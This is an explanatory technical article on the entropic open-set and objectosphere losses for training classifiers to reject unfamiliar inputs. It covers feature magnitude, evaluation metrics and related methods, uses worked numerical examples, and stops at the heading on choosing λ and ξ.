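# Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere Losses: Training Classifiers to Give Unfamiliar Inputs Small Features

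## Open-set classification and the role of feature magnitude

*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced the entropic open-set loss and the objectosphere loss, two training objectives for neural networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes and should reject inputs that belong to none of them. Training minimizes these losses, which are small when the network responds weakly to examples of unwanted inputs. A weak response means nearly equal probabilities for all the classes and a short vector in the layer just before the output.

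An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its listed classes, so a network trained on the ten handwritten digits will label a letter as a digit (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*). Open-set classification, often called open-set recognition, is the task of labelling inputs from the listed classes correctly while rejecting all others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) treats novelty detection as the extreme case with a single listed class, and out-of-distribution detection as a wider field that shares the same core problem.

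### Three kinds of class

Dhamija, Günther and Boult illustrate the terms with an example. The digits 0 to 9 are the known classes, which the network must tell apart, so the number of known classes, C, is 10. Handwritten Latin letters are the negatives, which the network learns to reject during training. Characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, represent the unknown classes. They do not appear in training, and the network should reject all of them at test time.

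A network might have to reject inputs from endlessly many classes, so the negatives can only be a small sample of them. Papers often call negatives "known unknowns" and the rest "unknown unknowns". Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, judged the first phrase "more confusing than helpful" and wrote "negative classes" instead. "Background", "garbage" and "outlier" data usually mean the same thing as negatives. A test on new images of the negatives, here letters, shows whether the network learned to reject them. Only a test on unknown classes, here Devanagari, shows whether it also rejects classes that were absent from training.

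### From features to probabilities

A classifying network first passes the input x through many layers, which turn it into a list of numbers called the feature vector, F(x). The final layer holds one weight vector W_c for each known class c. It takes the dot product of F(x) with each weight vector (multiply matching entries, then add) and so produces a raw score per class, the logit l_c(x). Some networks also add a constant, the bias, to each logit; the arithmetic below leaves it out. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

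S_c(x) = exp(l_c(x)) / [exp(l_1(x)) + … + exp(l_C(x))]

The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the maximum softmax score.

A dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, write the logit in this form:

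l_c(x) = ||W_c|| × ||F(x)|| × cos(α_c)

where α_c is the angle between F(x) and W_c. Training fixes the weight vectors, so a test input can affect its logits only through the direction of its feature vector and through its length ||F(x)||, the feature magnitude. Direction decides which class comes first. Magnitude multiplies all the logits by the same factor, and so decides by how much.

If an input has logits (4, 2, 0) for three classes, softmax gives probabilities of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). Halving the length of the feature vector without changing its direction reduces the logits to (2, 1, 0) and changes the probabilities to about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The first class is still the most probable, but by a smaller margin. If the vector shrinks to zero, all three logits are zero and each class has a probability of one third. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference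 between their logits, so halving the features reduces the ratio of the first class's probability to the second's from e², or about 7.4, to e, or about 2.7.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) proves that the maximum softmax score falls as the feature vector shortens, whatever the weight vectors are. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) similarly shows that multiplying all the logits by a factor greater than 1 does not change the predicted class and never lowers its probability.

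A short enough feature vector forces low confidence, because the difference between the logits of classes a and b is at most ||F(x)|| × ||W_a − W_b||. But a long feature vector need not give high confidence. If it points midway between two weight vectors of equal length, those two classes have equal logits regardless of how long it is, and if it is orthogonal to every weight vector, all the logits are zero.

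Standard training already lengthens the features of known classes. It uses cross-entropy, a loss equal to −log S_c(x) for the correct class c. If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss is 0.14; doubling the feature vector raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. Once the vector's direction favours the correct class, extra length reduces the loss, and *Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) reports that feature length keeps growing during training. Training does not reward longer features for inputs the network never sees. Dhamija and colleagues found that their digit network gave unfamiliar inputs features about a third as long as those of digits, although PostMax, a later scoring method, is based on the opposite observation in large photograph collections. The 2018 losses train the network to widen the gap seen with digits.

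### Two older remedies

The simplest way to give a classifier a reject option is to reject any input whose maximum softmax score falls below a threshold. This requires no negative training examples or retraining, but it assumes that the classifier will spread probability over all the known classes when given an input from an unknown one.

Dhamija and colleagues object that softmax cannot assign probability to "none of these". Its outputs must sum to 1 over the known classes, and they depend only on differences between logits. The logits (−6, −8, −10) therefore produce the same probabilities as (4, 2, 0), even though each is 10 lower. Ofer Matan and colleagues raised the same objection in 1990 and proposed adding a constant, e^α, to the denominator of the softmax. With α = 0, the logits (4, 2, 0) still give the first class a probability of 0.85, while (−6, −8, −10) give it less than 0.003.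 In the 2018 digit network, trained with plain cross-entropy and no negatives, most Devanagari characters got a high score for some digit. A threshold strict enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the digits.

Matan's constant behaves like an extra output that training never adjusts, whereas the other remedy trains that output. An extra-class classifier has C + 1 outputs and is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, with every negative labelled as the last class. In the running example, it would have eleven outputs, ten for digits and one for "letter". Object detectors have long worked this way because most of the image regions they examine contain nothing of interest. At test time, Palechor and colleagues ignore the extra output and take the maximum score over the known classes. A high probability on that output already lowers the others, and a low one doesn't favour any particular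 digit.

Dhamija and colleagues give two arguments against the extra class. First, it requires the network to gather all unwanted inputs into one region of feature space, even those that look like a known class. A handwritten "l" must be grouped with "w" and "k", away from the "1" it resembles. If the network instead rejects inputs by giving them short feature vectors, the "l" can keep pointing in the direction of "1" as long as it stays near the origin. Second, an extra class trained on letters helps with Devanagari only if the letters represent unwanted inputs in general. That is true by construction in benchmarks whose test background resembles their training background, but there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. When Dhamija and colleagues trained an extra class on letters, most Devanagari characters fell into its region, but many overlapped with the digits, and some of those were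 far from the origin and received high digit probabilities.

The geometric point applies only to the extra class, but the worry about data applies to any method that trains on negatives, including the two 2018 losses. Each depends on what it learns from letters carrying over to other scripts.

### Measuring an open-set classifier

Such a classifier can fail by mislabelling a digit, by rejecting a digit, or by accepting a character it should have refused. Dhamija and colleagues track these errors with two rates, both of which depend on the threshold θ:

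CCR(θ) = known test inputs given their correct class with a score of at least θ, divided by all known test inputs

FPR(θ) = unknown test inputs given any known class with a score of at least θ, divided by all unknown test inputs

CCR stands for correct classification rate and FPR for false positive rate. Here are nine invented test inputs, five digits and four Devanagari characters, each with the network's prediction and maximum softmax score.

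| Input | Predicted digit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 3 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Digit 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Digit 7 | 7 | 0.91 |
| Digit 4 | 9 | 0.85 |
| Digit 5 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Devanagari character | 3 | 0.93 |
| Devanagari character | 8 | 0.55 |
| Devanagari character | 0 | 0.40 |
| Devanagari character | 1 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier accepts four of the five digits but labels the 4 as a 9, so only three count and CCR is 3/5, or 0.60. It also accepts one of the four Devanagari characters, so FPR is 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.94 rejects that character but also rejects the 7, which lowers FPR to 0 and CCR to 0.40. At a threshold of zero, the classifier accepts everything, so FPR is 1 and CCR is 0.80, the network's plain accuracy on digits.

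Dhamija and colleagues plot CCR against FPR at every threshold and call the result the Open-Set Classification Rate curve, which they adapted from open-set face recognition. Each rate has its own denominator, so including ten times as many unknown inputs in the test set would shift overall accuracy but not the curve. Squaring all the scores would also leave the curve unchanged, because it alters the thresholds but not the ranking of the inputs.

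Researchers often summarize the CCR-against-FPR curve with a single number, the area under it, called AUOSCR. AUROC, the older and more common measure, is the area under a similar curve that replaces CCR with the share of known inputs accepted, whether or not they are labelled correctly. *OpenAUC* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to interpret both areas as probabilities for a randomly drawn pair of one known and one unknown input. AUROC is the probability that the known input has the higher score, and AUOSCR is the probability that it has both the higher score and the correct label. The five digits and four Devanagari characters form twenty such pairs. The digit has the higher score in 17 of them, so AUROC is 0.85. Three of those 17 involve the mislabelled 4, so AUOSCR is 14/20, or 0.70. If the network had mislabelled all five digits with the same scores, AUROC would still be 0.85,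 but AUOSCR would be zero. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a study of classifiers for closely similar classes, calls AUROC flawed for this reason and reports AUOSCR together with CCR at an FPR of 5%.

A further weakness, which matters more in practice, is that both areas barely reflect performance at very low FPRs. Suppose a digit reader meets 1,000 digits and 100,000 other marks in a day. At an FPR of 0.1 it accepts 10,000 marks that are not digits, ten times the number of real digits; at 0.001 it accepts 100. If a person has to check whatever the system accepts, those false positives are labour costs, as Palechor and colleagues note. But the part of the curve below an FPR of 0.001 takes up only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so it adds almost nothing to either area. Many papers therefore draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale and report CCR at a few fixed values of FPR.

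Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for this task, and their results show how it can lead a user who can tolerate few false positives to choose the wrong scoring method. They trained a network with plain cross-entropy on 116 dog breeds, tested it with photographs of things that are not animals, and compared two ways of scoring the same network. One used the largest logit. The other, OpenMax, lowers a class's score when the features lie unusually far from that class's average. The largest logit has a clearly higher AUROC, 0.969 to 0.920. At an FPR of 0.001, however, it correctly recognises 14% of the dogs, compared with 28% for OpenMax. At an FPR of 0.1, the largest logit is ahead again, with 66% to OpenMax's 62%.

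AUOSCR takes into account whether known inputs are classified correctly, but Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, warn that it too averages over all possible thresholds, while a working system uses only one. Some networks also give many unknown inputs a score of 1 to within numerical precision, so no threshold reaches a low FPR and the curve has no points there. Bisgin and colleagues do not compute the area in such cases, because the curves of different methods then cover different ranges of FPR. Wang and colleagues defend a single threshold-free number because the best threshold depends on the proportion of unknown inputs, which nobody knows in advance. Both arguments have merit, but CCR at a stated low FPR is the safer guide wherever a paper reports it.

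Van den Bergh and colleagues report the areas and CCR at fixed FPRs, and add a measure called operational open-set accuracy. To compute it, they choose a threshold on validation data, which contain known classes and negatives, and then take a weighted average of CCR and 1 − FPR on the test data. With their weights, this average is the share of all test inputs that the system handles correctly. If the threshold chosen on validation data were 0.80, the accuracy on the nine inputs above would be six out of nine.

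## The entropic open-set loss: uniform probabilities for negatives

The entropic open-set loss treats known classes as ordinary training does and gives negatives a target of their own, an equal probability for every known class. For a training example x, Dhamija and colleagues define it as

J_E(x) = −log S_c(x), if x belongs to known class c

J_E(x) = −(1/C) × [log S_1(x) + … + log S_C(x)], if x is a negative

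The first line is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is cross-entropy with a different label. An image of the digit 3 has the label 1 for "3" and 0 for the other nine digits, while a letter has the label 1/10 for each of the ten digits. The network keeps its ten outputs, and the training code changes so little that Dhamija and colleagues promised visitors to their 2018 conference poster a one-line version.

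### The minimum and the gradient

The negative term measures how far the network's output is from uniform. The usual measure of such a gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. From the uniform distribution U, which gives each class 1/C, to the output S(x), it is the average over the classes of log[(1/C) / S_c(x)]. Splitting that logarithm in two gives, for a negative,

J_E(x) = log C + KL(U || S(x))

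A KL divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The smallest possible loss for a negative is therefore log C, which occurs only when the network gives every class a probability of 1/C. With ten digit classes, a letter that gets uniform probabilities still contributes log 10, or about 2.303, to the training loss.

With three known classes, a negative with logits (2, 0, 0) has softmax probabilities of (0.787, 0.106, 0.106). Their negative logarithms are 0.240, 2.240 and 2.240, and the loss is the average of these, 1.573. The minimum loss is log 3, or 1.099, and the excess of 0.474 is the KL divergence.

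The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the class's current probability minus its target, S_c(x) − 1/C. Here the gradient is (0.454, −0.227, −0.227). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the other two equally. The same rule applies to an example of a known class, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

The loss takes its name from entropy, the sum of −S_c log S_c over the classes, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy is greatest for the uniform distribution, so maximizing it directly would lead to the same target, but it would give a poor training signal for negatives that the network confidently assigns to one class. If a negative has logits (10, 0, 0), the first class has a probability of 0.9999, and the gradient of the entropy with respect to that class's logit has a magnitude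 of only about 0.0009. The entropic open-set loss corrects such confident mistakes most strongly. Its gradient at the same point is 0.667, close to the largest value possible with three classes.

### The same target in other methods

Lee and colleagues (2017) had already trained networks toward uniform probabilities before Dhamija and colleagues did. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, they added β × KL(U || S(x)) to the cross-entropy on known classes. That term differs from the negative term above only by the constant log C, which has no gradient. With β = 1 and the same data, the two losses therefore train a network identically. Lee and colleagues applied the term to real photographs and to artificial examples from a second network, which they trained to produce inputs near the edge of the known classes. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*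 does not cite their paper, and Dhamija and colleagues may have arrived at the formula independently.

Other researchers were working on similar ideas around the same time. Lee and colleagues mention two other papers from 2017 that minimized a similar KL term for different purposes, one of them to penalize overconfident outputs in general. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, list four more that lower a network's confidence on anomalous inputs, the oldest from 2016. Dhamija and colleagues added the link between uniform probabilities and short feature vectors.

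Lee and colleagues raised the concern that the extra term might make the network worse at its original task, but found that it did not in their tests. Accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was 93.8% with plain cross-entropy and 94.2% with the added term. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds, accuracy was 80.1% without the term and 80.6% with it. In both tests, however, the negatives were easy to tell from the known classes, because each set of images served as the negatives for the other.

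Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, is the best-known relative. The name covers a broad recipe, in which the term for outliers depends on the task. For a classifier that rejects inputs by their maximum softmax score, the recipe is to minimize

(average of −log S_c(x) over known examples) + λ × (average cross-entropy from U to S(x) over negatives)

Van den Bergh and colleagues call this essentially equivalent to the entropic open-set loss, apart from the weight on negatives. Hendrycks and colleagues set this weight, λ, to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, while the entropic open-set loss normally uses 1.

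The weight affects the best output for ambiguous inputs, but not for inputs that are plainly negatives. If a network receives equal numbers of handwritten 1s and l's that it cannot tell apart, it has to give them all the same output, and the output with the lowest combined loss is a blend of the two targets. With ten digits and a weight of 1, the best probability for "1" is 0.55. With a weight of 0.5, it is 0.70. A lower weight therefore preserves confidence in known classes that resemble negatives, but it also makes the network more confident on the negatives that resemble those classes.

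The number of negatives can also affect their weight in the loss. A program that averages the entropic open-set loss over one pooled training set, with twice as many negatives as known examples, gives the negatives twice the total weight of the known examples unless it corrects for this. Outlier exposure averages over known examples and negatives separately, so adding negatives does not change the balance.

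The remaining differences are procedural. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned already trained classifiers with outliers, for ten passes through the data in most image experiments and two in text classification. They report that training with outliers from the start can work even better. They chose λ using validation outliers unlike those in the test, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned β separately for each test set, using 1,000 images from it. These differences don't affect the form of the loss, so findings about how outlier exposure shapes a network's features should also apply to the entropic open-set loss, allowing for the weight.

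### From the logits back to the features

The loss mentions only probabilities. Its effect on the feature vector follows from the chain rule. Each logit is the dot product of W_c and F(x), so the gradient with respect to F(x) is the sum of the weight vectors, each multiplied by its logit's gradient:

gradient = (S_1 − 1/C) × W_1 + … + (S_C − 1/C) × W_C

This is the average of the weight vectors weighted by the network's probabilities, minus their plain average.

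Suppose the features have two dimensions and the three weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart: W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (−0.5, 0.866) and W_3 = (−0.5, −0.866). The feature vector (1.333, 0) gives logits of (1.333, −0.667, −0.667), which are the earlier logits (2, 0, 0) lowered by 0.667 each, so the probabilities are the same. The gradient with respect to the features is (0.680, 0), and a step of size 1 against it would move the vector to (0.653, 0), roughly halving its length. Real training changes F(x) indirectly, by adjusting the layers that produce it, and also adjusts the weight vectors.

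If the final layer has no biases, a small enough step against the gradient shortens the feature vector of any negative with unequal logits. This is because the dot product of F(x) with the gradient equals the probability-weighted average of the logits minus their plain average, and softmax gives more weight to larger logits, so the difference is positive unless all the logits are equal. For a correctly classified known example, this dot product is negative, which is why standard training lengthens features. Van den Bergh and colleagues accordingly describe the entropic open-set loss and outlier exposure as implicitly manipulating feature magnitude.

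Dhamija and colleagues do not use this gradient argument. They reason from the minimum of the loss, in two lemmas and a theorem.

**Lemma 1.** For a negative, the loss is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/C. The published proof starts from uniform probabilities, raises some of them, lowers others by the same total, and expands the logarithms as power series. The first-order terms cancel, and the remaining terms can only increase the loss. As written, the proof covers only probabilities up to 2/C, so it doesn't cover the 0.787 in the three-class example. The KL formula doesn't have this restriction.

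**Lemma 2.** The loss is smallest when all the logits are equal, because softmax gives equal probabilities in that case and no other.

**Theorem 1.** If the final layer has no biases, a feature vector of zero minimizes the loss for a negative. All the logits are then zero, so Lemma 2 applies.

The digit network behaves as the theorem suggests. With plain cross-entropy, Devanagari characters had an average feature length of 32.3. With the entropic open-set loss and letters as negatives, that average fell to 1.5, and their average output entropy rose from 0.318 to 1.984, against a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. The average feature length of digits also fell, from 94.9 to 50.1, even though both losses treat digits the same way. The ratio of digit to Devanagari feature length still grew from about 3 to about 33.

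That network has only two feature dimensions, however, and this makes it a special case.

### Long features with equal logits

Theorem 1 shows that zero features are sufficient for the minimum. They are not necessary, as Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge. Any feature vector that gives equal logits will do, and the logits of classes a and b are equal whenever

(W_a − W_b) · F(x) = 0

Comparing each class with the last one gives C − 1 such equations. If the differences between weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), each equation removes one dimension from the feature space. With M feature dimensions, the feature vectors that minimize the loss form a flat subspace of M − (C − 1) dimensions.

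Dhamija and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify CIFAR-10, with a feature layer of 1,024 dimensions. With ten classes, the subspace has 1,015 dimensions, so a feature vector can change in all but nine independent directions without affecting the probabilities. The digit network has two feature dimensions, and two independent equations leave only the origin, so a uniform output requires a zero feature vector. The drop to 1.5 measured there is therefore little evidence of how a wide network would behave.

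Suppose the three-class example has a third feature dimension, and all three weight vectors have a zero in that position. The feature vector (0, 0, 10) has length 10, but its three logits are zero, so its loss is 1.099, the minimum. The gradient with respect to the features is a combination of the weight vectors, so it has no component along the third dimension and doesn't shrink the feature vector in that direction, however long it is.

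Dhamija and colleagues regard such solutions as fragile, because a small disturbance might quickly lower the entropy. This depends on the kind of disturbance. Adding a fixed small vector changes the logits by the same amount whether the feature is long or short, but rotation affects long features more. Turning (0, 0, 10) by five degrees toward W_1 raises the first class's probability from 0.33 to 0.65, while the same turn applied to (0, 0, 1) raises it only to 0.36. Small changes in the weight vectors during training also have an effect proportional to feature length. Short features are less sensitive to rotation and weight changes, so the objectosphere loss adds an explicit penalty on length.

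If a bias b_c is added to each logit, the logits at a zero feature vector equal the biases, so the probabilities there are uniform only if the biases are equal. In the two-dimensional example, biases of (1, 0, 0) give the first class a probability of 0.58 at the origin. The minimum of the loss moves to (−0.667, 0), where the feature vector points away from W_1 and cancels the bias. With ten classes and two feature dimensions, making all the logits equal requires solving nine equations in two unknowns, and in general no feature vector satisfies them all.

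Leaving out the biases seems to do little harm when the known classes are equally common. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that if every class has the same total weight in the loss, cross-entropy reaches its minimum with equal biases, which can all be zero. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the ten equally large classes of CIFAR-10, its biases stayed within a few hundredths of zero. The biases spread apart when some classes had far more examples than others and the loss did not compensate.

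When the known classes are unequal in size, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the output for outliers could match the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution, although uniform worked well enough on their data. A layer without biases could not produce that target from a zero feature vector. If half the known examples belonged to the first of three classes and a quarter to each of the others, the first class would need a bias log 2, or 0.69, above the other two. Theorem 1 therefore depends on the uniform target as well as on the absence of biases.

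### Neural collapse and the unused dimensions

Where, then, do a wide network's features for unfamiliar inputs end up? Part of the answer depends on how the known classes arrange themselves. When training continues after a network has learned to classify all its training examples correctly, the features of known classes tend toward a regular pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, give its four properties:

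- The features of each class converge on the class's average, or class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- Each weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reproduces measurements in which the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1) during training. The corresponding angle is 120 degrees for three classes, as in the example, and about 96 degrees for ten. The class means are then the corners of a regular shape with C − 1 dimensions. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), later theory shows that this arrangement minimizes cross-entropy under mild conditions.

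In the ideal pattern, with the centre at zero, the origin is the point equally far from every class mean. The weight vectors also sum to zero, so the gradient for a negative is the average of the weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the network is nearly certain that a letter is a 1, that average is almost equal to the weight vector of "1", and the loss pushes the letter's features away from the class mean of "1" and straight toward the origin.

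Many real networks end their feature layer with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the average feature cannot be zero. Li and colleagues cite proofs that the class means then end up at right angles to one another. The origin is still equally far from all of them if they are equally long, but it is now at a corner of the arrangement instead of its centre.

Li and colleagues' paper bears only indirectly on the entropic open-set loss, although its title suggests that it covers the open-set case. In their setting, some classes have a weight vector but no training examples. There are no negatives, and every feature vector has a fixed length of 1, so none can shrink. They prove that the known classes still reach neural collapse, while the weight vectors of the empty classes merge into one, which approaches a right angle to the others. This describes unused outputs rather than the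 features of unwanted inputs. Their more useful result here is that the average of the known class means tends to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. In practice this can be slow. After 1,000 passes through the data with cross-entropy, the average had a length of 0.06 when 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 had examples, and 0.46 when three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 did.

Neural collapse leaves most of a wide feature space empty, and unfamiliar inputs can occupy that space even when the network wasn't trained on negatives. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 alone and tracked the average feature vector of images from CIFAR-100 and SVHN. During training, that average became nearly perpendicular to the CIFAR-10 class means. They therefore score an input by the share of its feature length that lies in the main directions of the known classes.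 If so, an unfamiliar image has a small component in those directions, but its whole feature vector may be long. This evidence is about averages, though, and an average can be perpendicular to the class means even when many individual feature vectors are not.

Training with a uniform target appears to leave the empty dimensions largely unused. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared features on CIFAR-10 before and after outlier exposure, with SVHN images as the unknown inputs. Afterwards the SVHN features were more tightly clustered and farther from those of the known classes, but they lay in almost the same subspace. This would be expected if the gradient mainly moves features toward the centre within the space of the weight vectors. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from plots of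 two known classes in three dimensions.

Wu and colleagues then deliberately pushed the negatives out of that subspace. They kept the outlier exposure term and added the average absolute cosine between a negative's features and each weight vector. This term is zero when the features are perpendicular to all the weight vectors, and it doesn't depend on the features' length. Another term pulled known features toward their own class's weight vector. On CIFAR-100, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the resulting network accepted 29.6% of unfamiliar ones, 8.2 percentage points fewer than with outlier exposure alone. The comparison changes several things at once, including the rejection score, although Wu and colleagues report that the maximum softmax score does nearly as well. The result still counts against the idea that good rejection requires short features, because the direction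 of the features can also produce a uniform output. *BootOOD* (2025) uses both length and direction, training a separate part of the network to give artificial outliers shorter features that point away from the known classes.

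## The objectosphere loss: an explicit penalty on feature magnitude

Under the entropic open-set loss, a negative with the feature vector (0, 0, 10) from the three-class example already has the smallest possible loss, so training leaves its length alone. The objectosphere loss adds a term that depends on length directly. Dhamija and colleagues define it as

J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ × max(ξ − ||F(x)||, 0)², if x belongs to a known class

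J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ × ||F(x)||², if x is a negative

J_E is the entropic open-set loss, λ (lambda) is a positive weight, and ξ (xi) is the feature magnitude below which the loss penalizes a known example. The "objectosphere" is the region of feature space at least ξ from the origin, where the features of known classes are supposed to lie.

With ξ = 10 and λ = 0.01, a feature vector of length 4 has a penalty of 0.01 × (10 − 4)² = 0.36 if it comes from a known class and 0.01 × 4² = 0.16 if it comes from a negative. At length 10, the penalty is 0 for the known class and 1 for the negative.

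### What each penalty does to a feature vector

The gradient of the penalty on negative examples with respect to the features is 2λF(x). It points along the feature vector, so a gradient descent step shortens the vector without changing its direction. With λ = 0.01, a step of size 1 shortens the vector by 2%, so a length of 4 becomes 3.92. Every dimension shrinks in the same proportion, including those that have no effect on the logits, so (0, 0, 10) becomes (0, 0, 9.8).

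For a known example with a length between 0 and ξ, the gradient of the penalty is

−2λ × (ξ − ||F(x)||) × F(x)/||F(x)||

where F(x)/||F(x)|| is the vector of length 1 in the same direction. A step of size 1 now lengthens the vector from 4 to 4.12. The push is strongest near the origin and fades to nothing at ξ. A zero vector has no direction, so the formula doesn't apply there, but the gradient of the cross-entropy is generally not zero at the origin and can still move the features outward.

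Both penalties matter most where the gradient of J_E is small. In the two-dimensional example with three weight vectors of length 1, a correctly classified known example at (4, 0) has a probability of 0.995. Cross-entropy pushes it outward with a gradient of only 0.007, compared with 0.12 from the penalty. If the correct class were the second one, the penalty would push just as hard in the wrong direction, but the cross-entropy gradient of 1.73 would outweigh it. For a negative at (1.333, 0), the gradient is 0.680 from the uniform-probability term and 0.027 from the penalty.

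The penalty on a known example is zero once its feature vector is longer than ξ, but lengthening the vector further can still reduce the cross-entropy. ξ is therefore a minimum length for known features, which can end up far longer.

### A single minimum for each negative

**Theorem 2.** If the final layer has no biases, the objectosphere loss for a negative is smallest when, and only when, the feature vector is zero.

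The proof needs only the KL formula for J_E, which shows that J_E is at least log C for every feature vector. When the feature vector is zero, all the logits are zero, so J_E equals log C. The penalty is also zero, so the total loss is log C. For any other feature vector, J_E is still at least log C and the penalty is positive, so the total is larger.

The published proof compares the zero vector only with vectors that are perpendicular to every weight vector. A vector that gives every class the same nonzero logit also minimizes J_E, and the argument above covers that case too.

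With the final layer fixed, zero is also the only feature vector at which the gradient for a negative vanishes. The dot product of F(x) with the full gradient is the probability-weighted average of the logits, minus their plain average, plus 2λ||F(x)||². For any nonzero F(x), the difference between the averages is never negative and the last term is positive, so a small enough gradient descent step shortens the vector.

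The theorem does not hold when there are biases. With biases of (1, 0, 0), the entropic open-set loss in the two-dimensional example is smallest at (−0.667, 0). Adding the penalty with λ = 0.01 moves the minimum only to about (−0.641, 0), where the features still mostly cancel the bias. A very large λ would move the minimum close to the origin, but the probabilities there are not uniform.

More importantly, the theorem treats each feature vector as free to move independently. A real network produces all its feature vectors with one shared set of weights, so shortening the features of one input also changes those of similar inputs, including known examples that resemble negatives. Some starting points are also worse than the formula implies. If the feature layer replaces negative numbers with zero, a known example lands exactly at the origin when all the numbers entering that step are negative.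 The step then passes no gradient back, so the loss on that example can't move it away from the origin.

The theorem also doesn't establish how close training gets to the minimum, or what happens to unknown classes, which contribute nothing to the loss. In the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, adding the penalty raised the average feature length of Devanagari characters from 1.5 under the entropic open-set loss to 2.2. The average for digits also rose, from 50.1 to 76.8, so the ratio between the two grew slightly, from about 33 to 35. Dhamija and colleagues expect this kind of scaling, because a larger ξ generally lengthens all the features, and they argue that only the separation matters. By that standard, the added penalty changed little in this network, at least on average.

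### The origin and the extra class

An extra-class classifier rewards long features for negatives. Its loss for a negative is −log S_{C+1}(x), where C + 1 is the extra output, and this falls as the feature vector lengthens in the direction of that output's weight vector. Van den Bergh and colleagues derive a length that is enough to give the top output a probability above 1 − ε. For a network with C + 1 outputs, it is

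||F(x)|| > [log((1 − ε)/ε) + log C] / δ

where δ is the gap between the two largest logits divided by the feature length. With ten digits, one extra class and a target probability of 0.99, the numerator is 4.60 + 2.30, or 6.90. If the eleven weight vectors have length 1 and lie as far apart as possible, δ is at most 1.1, so the features need a length of about 6.3. Training usually keeps weight vectors short, which makes δ smaller and the required length greater. A letter labelled "extra class" therefore needs long features for a confident output, just as a digit does. Van den Bergh and colleagues were surprised to find that the trained extra-class networks nevertheless gave negatives and unknown classes shorter features than known classes.

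Dhamija and colleagues object that an extra class must gather all negatives in one region. Taken literally, the objectosphere loss is stricter still, because at its minimum all negatives lie at a single point, the origin. But negatives become easier to reject before they reach it. If a handwritten "l" has features that point toward "1", each reduction in their length makes the "l" easier to reject. The origin borders every class's region, so a negative can approach it from wherever it starts. With an extra class and no biases, the same "l" would stay closer to "1" than to the extra class, however short its features became.

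Dhamija and colleagues also suggest that the network might save capacity by not having to learn features specific to the negatives. But it still has to detect some difference between an "l" and a "1" before it can give the letter a small feature vector and the digit a large one.

### The scaled score

Once training has separated the lengths, a system can also use them at test time. Dhamija and colleagues propose multiplying each class's probability by the feature magnitude:

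scaled score for class c = S_c(x) × ||F(x)||

The system then accepts an input if its largest scaled score reaches a threshold. Suppose two inputs both have a maximum softmax score of 0.90, but their features have lengths of 12 and 2. A threshold on the softmax score cannot separate them, but a threshold between their scaled scores of 10.8 and 1.8 can. Such pairs occur because a long vector near the boundary between two classes can produce the same probability as a short one that points straight at a class.

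Multiplying every class's probability by the feature length never changes the predicted class, only how the system ranks inputs for rejection. The scaled score has no upper limit, and its typical size depends on the network, so each network needs its own threshold.

Multiplying the softmax score by feature length can give a high score to an unknown input that the softmax score alone would have handled correctly. In the three-dimensional example, (0, 0, 20) gives each class a probability of one third, but its scaled score is 6.7, higher than the 4.0 for a confidently classified known example at (4, 0, 0). The length penalty discourages such long vectors for training negatives, but an unknown class could still produce them. In the 2018 tests, scaling helped a ResNet-18 with many feature dimensions but not the two-dimensional digit network.

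A system trained with the loss does not have to use this score. Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, trained a small network on top of an existing face recognizer and compared faces by the cosine between their feature vectors, which ignores length. They had tried similarity measures that include length but left them out because of unresolved problems.

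### Choosing λ and ξ

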